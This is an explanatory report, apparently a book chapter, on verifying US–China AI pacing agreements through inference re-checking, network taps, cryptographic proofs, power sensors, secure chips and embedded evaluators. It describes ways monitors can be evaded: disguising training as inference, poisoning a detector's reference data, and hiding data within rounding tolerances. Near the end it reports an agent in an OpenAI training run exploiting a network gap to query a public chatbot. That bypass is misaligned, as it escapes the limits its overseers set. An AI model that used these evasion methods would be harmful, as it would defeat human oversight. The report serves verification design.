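DiFR measures how far an answer departs from what the verifier's own copy of the model would have written. A language model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ. To add variety, the software then adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and takes the token with the highest total:

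zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise comes from a random seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly, and its totals should differ from the operator's only by rounding. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is several times more efficient than generating the answer again. At each position, it finds the token with the highest total and subtracts the total for the token the operator reported. The gap is zero if the tokens are the same. A gap of 0.01 is probably rounding, while a gap of 3 suggests that the operator did something other than the declared work.

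To decide how large an average gap to tolerate, the verifier first runs the model honestly on trusted machines, using several types of chip if necessary, and measures how much the results vary. It then sets the threshold above nearly all of the honest results.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of the tokens from honest runs matched exactly. When they replaced a model with a version that stored its parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, which is cheaper to run, DiFR distinguished the two almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A second version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit model from only two tokens, but it can't establish that the operator chose the tokens honestly.

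The results were weaker when the verifier had to accept more than one type of chip. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard score then failed to detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, although other ways of combining the gaps did better. The tests allowed false alarms on up to 1% of honest batches, which could mean 32 false accusations over 3,200 separate checks, so a treaty would need a stricter threshold or larger batches. DiFR's developers have not tested the common setup in which a small model drafts text for a large one.

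Any tolerance in the checks leaves some room for deception. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much secret information an operator could hide in a model's answers while staying within the tolerance. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the checks reduced this to less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry. That is little for one server, but it could add up across the enormous number of answers a large data centre produces.

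The better remedy is to remove the differences. Inference can already repeat exactly when the chips, software and batch of requests are the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software whose results don't depend on the batch, reportedly with little loss of speed. An operator that used such software and logged its settings could agree to a tolerance of zero.

Even a perfect match shows only that a particular model wrote a particular answer, not what the answer was for. A model's attempt at a maths problem might go to a student or become training data for the next model, and the calculation would be the same either way.

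### Recording everything that enters and leaves

DiFR can check an answer only if the verifier knows about it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want to record all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that the operator cannot choose which work to show. Their device would sit on every cable that carries data in or out, and would handle each packet of data in four steps:

1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's address label that could carry a hidden message. It fills them with random numbers to which both sides have contributed, so neither side controls them.
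2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets could also carry a message.
3. It computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets, such as prompts and answers, and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The operator must send the matching data to a separate facility, which repeats the work and confirms that it produces the same traffic.

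Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Passive optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that divert some of the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can recompute every hash to confirm that nothing else is going to the verifier, and the verifier can check whether the operator's equipment has altered the hashes. This is a considerable advantage between rival governments, because nobody can reliably prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw.

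A hash of very short data can reveal the data. If it covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens and see which one matched. Hashing a hundred packets together solves this. The operator would also have to store its traffic, perhaps for a year. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the paper puts the disks at about €22.5 million on very wasteful assumptions, which is still less than 1% of the cost of the site.

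The design does not cover re-running the work or checking whether it was permitted, and it relies on someone else to rule out other cables or radio links. Its most important limitation is that it monitors the boundary of the data centre rather than the chips, so it makes the results of secret work hard to take out but does not stop the work itself. A developer could train a forbidden model and use it for research inside the same building, as long as it could get a few valuable conclusions out. Taps on the cables between the chips would help, and the group is working on those.

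The rounding problem also applies here. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips all producing answers and the operator controlling every one, the tolerance would let a one-terabyte model leak out in less than three days. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but had not built one when they published the design in June 2026.

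### The first pilots

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, describes two companies that have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that an operator has wiped a machine's memory, so that nothing from a secret job remains. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed of H100 servers for other people's verification methods. A government-funded team of attackers decides how to test the methods and publishes the results, including failures.

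The article reports no detection rates, costs or successful attacks for either project. Amodo's first attempt at a provable memory wipe reportedly took about a day for one rack, far too slow for routine use, and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Lucid's arrangement is the more informative test, since a method that catches accidental errors may still fail against someone trying to beat it. But a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and neither pilot involves a Chinese operator.

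### Proofs that need no re-running

All of these schemes need a facility where someone repeats the work. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's parameters. It can then prove mathematically that this model produces a given answer to a given prompt, without revealing the parameters, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

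Checking a calculation can be much quicker than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If A and B are tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, computing their product C in the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications. To check somebody else's C, one can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

This takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, and a wrong C will almost never pass. Proof systems apply related random tests to every step of the model, and zero-knowledge systems also mask the operator's replies so that they reveal nothing else.

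The operator still has to do far more work than it would to produce the answer alone, although the extra work has fallen quickly. The table compares zkLLM, an early system for language models, with two systems from 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one of the 2026 systems and describes the other, Anthropic's FlashProve.

| System | Largest model (parameters) | Cost of a proof | Does it hide the model? |
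|---|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM** (2024) | 13 billion | 16 minutes to commit to the model, 13 minutes to prove one pass through it | Yes |
| **Sable** (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, at least 41 times as long as computing them | No |
| **FlashProve** (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens on one H100, when working in batches | Yes |

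*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes about 71 to 93 times as much computing as ordinary processing of the same text. That makes proving every answer impractical, but an operator could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in 100,000 would increase its computing by roughly 0.1%. However, FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and AI agents work with texts hundreds of times longer. By default, it also proves only the one token that follows those 1,024.

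*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that gives up some of the secrecy. The operator commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, then reveals a few that the verifier picks at random. On a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The verifier sees a few of the model's parameters each time and could miss a small error.

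Sable and FlashProve also replace the model that companies run with a version that uses only whole numbers, because exact proofs can't tolerate rounding that varies. Solberg found that the top next token from Sable's version of one model matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Unless the operator serves the whole-number version to its customers, the proof is about a slightly different model from the one they use. Song instead proposes proving randomly chosen parts of the original calculation within a tolerance. With the default settings, an operator could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Lowering that to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315. The main demonstration so far used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

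Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives proving times for models with up to 13 billion parameters, partly by interpolating between measurements. For the largest model, proving a 512-token challenge took about 131 seconds. The training run described at the start used 17 trillion tokens, about 33 billion times as many. Here too, the verifier could ask for proofs of only random samples, and the developer would have to commit to the whole run first.

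Even a flawless proof shows only that the operator has a valid record of the declared calculation. As Song notes, it does not show which chips did what. An operator could produce perfect proofs on half of its chips and train a secret model on the other half. Re-running declared work has the same limit without snapshots on the chips, because a job the operator never declared is not in the sample.

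The verifier can narrow this gap by comparing the chip time available with the time the declared work needed. A site with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If the declared work checks out but would have needed only 2.4 million, the other 600,000 are unexplained. At that rate, the operator could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. But chips also stand idle for innocent reasons, such as repairs or low demand at night. Hashes and proofs can't show whether a chip was idle or busy, so the verifier would also need a physical measurement, such as how much power the chips draw.

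## Power sensors and secure chips

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one for customers. A verifier could clamp a sensor around the chip's power cable and look for the training pattern. Alternatively, the chip could keep a signed record of its work. That record would be far more detailed, but the verifier could trust it only as much as the chip, which may come from a company in the rival country.

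### Recognising training by its power use

Each training step ends by updating the model's parameters, which never happens in inference. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power dips briefly.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for such differences with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that wraps around a cable and measures changes in the current. They put it on the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 930 five-second traces. The traces covered 25 non-AI tasks and 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. A statistical classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Accuracy changed little when they kept only one reading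 in 256, so a much slower sensor might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. The disguises slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the hardest one. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised that to at least 98%. But they added the rule after seeing which disguise worked best, and a government with months to prepare could invent new disguises.

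Chips also have built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings from these sensors once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier recognised training with 98.2% accuracy overall and 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguised work. This method needs no extra equipment and works on a wider range of chips. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones unless the chip prevents this.

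### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier that learns from known disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded permitted work and flagged everything else. The recordings covered 23.4 hours on one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. The detector learned only from declared work (reading prompts, generating answers and waiting idle). It scored how unusual each five-second stretch of current looked and raised an alarm when three of five successive stretches scored above a threshold.

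On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Separate recordings contained training disguised in five ways, none of which were in the detector's training data. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, though the disguises were not designed to evade it.

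An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. A physics simulation can set it off too, so the verifier would have to ask the operator to explain.

The monitor's weak point is its reference, the recordings of permitted work. If they leave out a permitted task, the monitor usually raises obvious false alarms. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip later spent idle. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier records the reference, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. Training in only about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold was enough to conceal one kind of hidden training completely.

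The verifier should therefore supervise the recording and test the finished monitor by running some training that it ought to catch. This training has to closely resemble permitted work, because in the 5% case the monitor still caught ordinary training almost every time and missed only the hidden kind.

### One meter for a whole data centre

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then slow down together while they exchange corrections to the model, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such sites and tested a method that follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a training run. A meter that takes two readings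 a second would be enough for this method.

Only one of eight disguises hid more than about a quarter of the five-minute periods. Even against the strongest form of that disguise, the method caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93%. At that rate, a secret 29-day run would take 56 days, giving the verifier more time to find it.

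The evidence comes from a simulation because operators keep measurements of whole sites secret. Some ordinary work may also have a regular rhythm, for example when a model processes a large batch of documents. Some sites may have equipment that evens out their power demand to protect the grid, so the meter would have to be between that equipment and the chips.

Detecting this rhythm might be enough to verify a halt on all training. If an agreement only caps training compute, a site may be training legally, so the verifier has to find out how much computing it did.

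### How much hidden computing a power reading can rule out

The amount of computation is much harder to measure, because the energy each operation uses depends on how many digits the numbers have, their values, where the chip stores them and how fast the chip runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on one Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100. The same amount of electricity could therefore power very different amounts of computation.

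The chip's total energy has three parts:

energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead

The verifier sees only the total. It has to accept any total that honest work could have produced at the highest plausible cost. If the declared work really cost less, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work. Let β be the most hidden computing that the meter can't rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could have done at full speed in the declared number format. Then

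β = min[ h(r₁ − r₀)/q + E/(qC), (1 − h)γ ]

The first expression limits hidden work by energy and the second by time. Their terms are:

- h is the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. A larger h gives more cover for hidden work but leaves less time for it.
- r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, so r₁ − r₀ is the most that the operator could save on each one.
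- q is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The cheaper these are, the more of them the saved energy will buy.
- E is the uncertainty about the overhead, which includes the power that the chip draws when it isn't calculating.
- C is the number of declared-format operations that the chip could perform in the whole period.
- γ is how many times faster the chip could run the hidden work because of its number format. It is 2 on an A100 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work 8-bit ones.

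The measured costs were 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules for declared 16-bit operations and 0.51 for hidden 8-bit ones, and the overhead term came to 0.26. At h = 0.42, the energy limit is

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. This is the worst case, because any other h makes one of the limits tighter. On these figures, the meter can't rule out that the chip did more hidden work than its entire declared capacity.

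The formula assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once, which may be impossible. In a test on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. The true limit for the A100 is therefore probably between 0.41 and 1.16. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, the upper figure falls to 0.66. That restriction offers little reassurance about newer chips, because developers often train on them with 8-bit numbers.

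Further knowledge or assumptions lower the bound. Each row below keeps those above it.

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| **Only the number format of the declared work** | 1.16 |
| **What the declared work really cost, from re-running it** | 0.34 |
| **Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a real language model** | 0.071 |
| **The chip was in use throughout and never cold** | 0.059 |

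The second row is hard to reach because re-running the work reveals its energy use only if the verifier knows the original chip's clock speed, and there is not yet a practical way to measure that from outside. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. An antenna near the chips might eventually pick it up.

Even a fraction of 0.059 could hide a lot of computation at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for many chips at once, but if the same fraction applied to 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 5.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 196 days. At 0.66, the run would take 18 days.

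Recognising training is easier because it depends on the timing of the power use, which remains visible when each operation uses less energy. The operator can remove the dips or the rhythm only by rearranging the training itself, and the disguises that worked best made training slower or less efficient.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. If 100,000 chips did the same and their errors were independent, the verifier would receive

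100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000

false alarms an hour, far more than inspectors could follow up. Even that figure is uncertain. The alarm came while the chip was idle, and the test included less than half an hour of declared inference. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but it was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or 630,000 an hour across the site.

A dangerous training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, so the verifier could ignore single alarms and respond only when, say, 500 chips went off together. If each false alarm lasted 10 seconds, 11,000 an hour would leave about 30 chips in alarm at any moment. Chance would seldom push that number above 50, so a secret job on 5,000 chips would be obvious.

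But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. If the operator updated its software or gave its customers a new model, the power use of every chip might change at the same time. Kimpson found that a reference from a single recording session wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary answer generation on other days. Recording over several days solved that problem on one chip. An operator that often changed its models would often need new recordings, and each would be another opportunity to corrupt the reference.

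A meter for the whole site would raise far fewer alarms. In the simulations, the version that monitored a site for a full day had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per site per day. Across the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres larger than 10 MW, that would be at most one or two false alarms a day. Inspectors could handle that many if real data centres behave like the simulated ones.

### What chips could report about themselves

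A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or around a chip that reports or restricts how the operator uses the chip. Most such mechanisms start with secure boot. When the chip powers up, permanent code in the chip checks the digital signature of the first piece of software and runs it only if the signature shows that it is approved. That software checks the next piece in the same way, up to the operating system. Approved software then controls the chip and can perform several tasks for a verifier.

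A secure chip can run a secure enclave, which keeps data private even from the machine's owner. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the verifier supplies encrypted test questions. The enclave runs only the program that both have approved, and signs the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the technology.

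The software could also produce a signed usage report for every job, stating which code and data went in and which model came out. Re-running declared work cannot detect undeclared jobs, but if the chip could not run a job without producing a report, undeclared jobs would also leave a record. The software would still have to recognise a model or training data that the operator had deliberately scrambled, which is an unsolved problem.

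Offline licensing goes further by making a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly receives a new signed licence, which the verifier issues after checking the usage reports. Hidden or smuggled chips would soon become useless, even if nobody found them. But a government that issued the licences could also switch off its rival's data centres during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a refusal. Another option is to let the operator issue its own licences under observation, so that the verifier would know about every licence but could not block any.

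The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed for the British research agency ARIA in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box that would hold each AI chip and a small supervising processor. The supervisor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, and could prove that the chip had stayed within agreed limits without revealing what the chip was computing. It might, for instance, enforce a cap on the total compute of a training run. If the parties later agreed on a different rule, they could update the supervisor's software instead of replacing the chip.

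FlexHEGs are still a concept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel because it is simpler and could reduce risks sooner. A FlexHEG could later include it.

### Trusting a rival's silicon

In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would have to rely on chips that the other side designed.

| Chips | Verifier | What one side would fear |
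|---|---|---|
| **American chips in the United States** | China | The chips could sign false reports |
| **Chinese chips in China** | United States | The chips could sign false reports |
| **American chips in China** | United States | The chips could spy on the Chinese operator or shut down its data centres |

Secure boot shows that the chip started the approved software, but *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that it can't show that the chip itself is free of malicious changes. The chip's designer also usually holds the key that approves new software, and could use it to approve a version that signs false reports. To prevent this, the verifier would have to make sure that the designer's key no longer worked.

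An operator could also tamper with chips after buying them, but it would have to open them one at a time, which is impractical for thousands of chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging is more worrying, because every chip in the production run will have it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and such flaws can't be repaired once the chips are in use.

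A verifier can take chips apart and compare them with their official design. Laboratories already do this by removing a chip's layers one by one, up to about 100 of them, and scanning each with an electron microscope. If 1% of the chips had been altered, examining 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The examination destroys the chips, so at $30,000 each the sample would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. Governments could easily afford that. However, if the designer put a backdoor into the official design, every chip would match it. The verifier would have to study the design, which is among the designer's most valuable secrets.

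Existing security features have often proved vulnerable, even where nobody planted a flaw on purpose. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high official certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the secure enclaves and related technology of Intel and its competitor AMD. Apple has done better, and the protections of an up-to-date iPhone are much harder to break than they were in the early 2010s. But AI chip makers compete mainly on speed, and security can slow a chip down or delay its release.

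Chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the protection needed to the seals that nuclear inspectors use, which anyone can break but not without leaving a trace. If tampering leaves evidence and inspectors check chips at random, a state that alters thousands of them runs a high risk of being caught. This works against an operator who opens the hardware, but does little against a backdoor installed at the factory, because the seal stays intact.

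### Waiting for new chips or fitting devices to old ones

Published estimates of when this hardware will be ready are vague. Scher and Thiergart say only that building a data centre whose hardware both sides trust might take "years of collaboration". Open-source processors, whose designs anyone can inspect, are far slower than AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the FlexHEG designers as admitting that early versions "may need to compromise on security". Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and expected another $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms from a programme announced in 2025.

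Secure chips would take a year or two after going on sale to make up most of the world's stock, even if that stock kept growing at its recent rate. Replacing the older chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion.

Retrofitting avoids much of this expense. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers adding FlexHEG hardware to existing accelerators as well as building it into new ones. Baker and colleagues see power sensors and network taps as the best way to make existing chips verifiable. These devices can have simple, public designs that both governments inspect, and their makers don't have to sacrifice security for speed. If a device turns out to be flawed, replacing it costs far less than replacing the chip.

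Tight limits on hidden computing might still require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One device per rack would be much cheaper but less precise, and Kimpson has not tested using one probe to measure several chips at once. The most thorough network taps would also require redesigned parts close to the chips.

Baker and colleagues therefore think that external devices are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a violation still takes a great deal of compute and a verifier can tolerate a fairly large error. Once better algorithms have reduced the compute a violation takes, the parties may need the precision of secure chips, which they would have to start developing well in advance.

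## Inspectors, insiders and evaluators: checking what chips do not show

Perfect records from every chip would show how much computing a company did, but not how much its models improved. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

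### How a fixed compute limit wears out

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The estimate was based on language models released between 2012 and 2023.

The rate may now be much higher. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the result that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose half of the earlier rise came from more training compute and half from everything else, such as better algorithms and data. If compute still contributes 0.5 times the earlier total rate, everything else now contributes 1.4 times that rate, or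 2.8 times as much as before. The even split is a guess, and progress at one company on well-specified tasks may not carry over to other companies or tasks. Still, a halving time of four months no longer seems far-fetched.

The table shows how many H100s a violator would need to match, in 289 days, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the agreement begins.

| Time since the start | Halving every 12 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 4 months |
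|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **1 year** | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,250 |
| **2 years** | 2,500 | 1,250 | 160 |
| **3 years** | 1,250 | 440 | 20 |

Satellites can find a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so in every column the violation soon becomes too small for them to detect. The parties could lower the cap on a schedule. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the cap would have to fall by 65% a year to keep permitted models equally capable, reaching about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. That would subject many more ordinary companies to the limit, and hidden runs would be just as hard to find. Nobody knows the right schedule in advance, so someone would have to keep measuring the rate of progress.

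Limiting research on algorithms would slow the decay, but some of this research uses so few chips that no verifier would search for them. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. 4o4-ai, a website that summarises a METR study of the contest, gives a total speedup of 31 times and attributes roughly 21 of that to shallow and moderate contributions. Some of the tricks only make better use of the chips, and some may not work in a frontier model.

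### Progress that never appears as a training run

A finished model can also do more if it gets more inference. Take a model that solves some hard problem on 3% of its attempts, where software can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The model's parameters have not changed, and the chip records show only inference. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies use their own models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure is offhand, but it suggests that customers may learn little about what a developer can do from using its models.

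AI research by AI systems is even harder to observe from outside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration was due to AI. People remain in charge of the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR took that number from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The benchmark scores are better evidence, but the estimated speedup of 1.9 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

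The kind of speed limit Amodei wants would need measurements like this one. METR's figures show that Anthropic probably exceeded its old pace, but they are not precise enough to settle a dispute over whether it was going 1.6 or 2.6 times as fast. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for most of a season.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the terms). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Its agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, most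 closely resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people with continuing access | Six people for four months |
| **What they may see** | Internal tools and systems in general | Agreed models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Whom they may question** | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can propose others |
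| **What the company withholds** | Customer data, legally privileged material and, as a rule, model architecture | Whatever is outside the agreed scope, technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
| **What they may publish** | Their own assessments, without prior approval | Two reports; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof |
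| **What the company may redact** | Only narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Both teams may comment on redactions in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only group in the top tier of a three-tier system. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

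The assessment of Anthropic's speed was a separate project with weaker terms, which let Anthropic redact anything in it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This makes pacing difficult, because the evidence that would best show how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals speed up.

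ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the narrower jobs OpenAI gave its other three assessors. METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce reviews its alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious omission for a rival that wants to know whether OpenAI is keeping a promise to slow down.

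The assessors also have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, raised this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) because Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

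Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company thinks evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. But bank examiners work for an authority that can demand records and order a bank to change its conduct. METR can do neither and is there because Anthropic invited it.

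In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is surely right about a whole laboratory, but pacing can involve smaller questions, and six people might well be able to confirm that one named training run had not started.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Its willingness to contradict a company it assesses is better evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and said it expected changes to the public text. In November it wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic probably wanted more than praise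 when it chose METR, but METR still has some reason to stay on good terms with a company that can end the arrangement.

### What an outsider could have confirmed about OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 is a practical test case. An agent in a training run had used a gap in the company's network restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which they used tools.

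This was the second pause in three months. In August, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller-scale training continued.

A competitor could check very little of what OpenAI announced. Satellite images would have shown warm data centres, because OpenAI was still serving customers. A power meter at the right site might have shown that a large synchronised run had ended, but not whether it had been paused, had finished or had broken down. No outside measurement could have shown which models OpenAI counted as its "most capable". The pause ended when training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security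 overhaul* (2026) reports.

An evaluator inside with the right access could have done much better. They could have compared the list of running jobs before and after 20 September, checked what a random sample of chips was doing, and asked researchers separately how they spent the week. If they had already seen the training schedule, they could also have judged how much work the pause delayed.

OpenAI has since built a register that would suit such a check. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that every research job receives an identifier, and the software that runs a model must get permission from a central service before producing output. If the service fails, the models stop. OpenAI also looks for models that bypass the system. An outside verifier would have to repeat that search, because the register cannot show jobs that were never entered in it.

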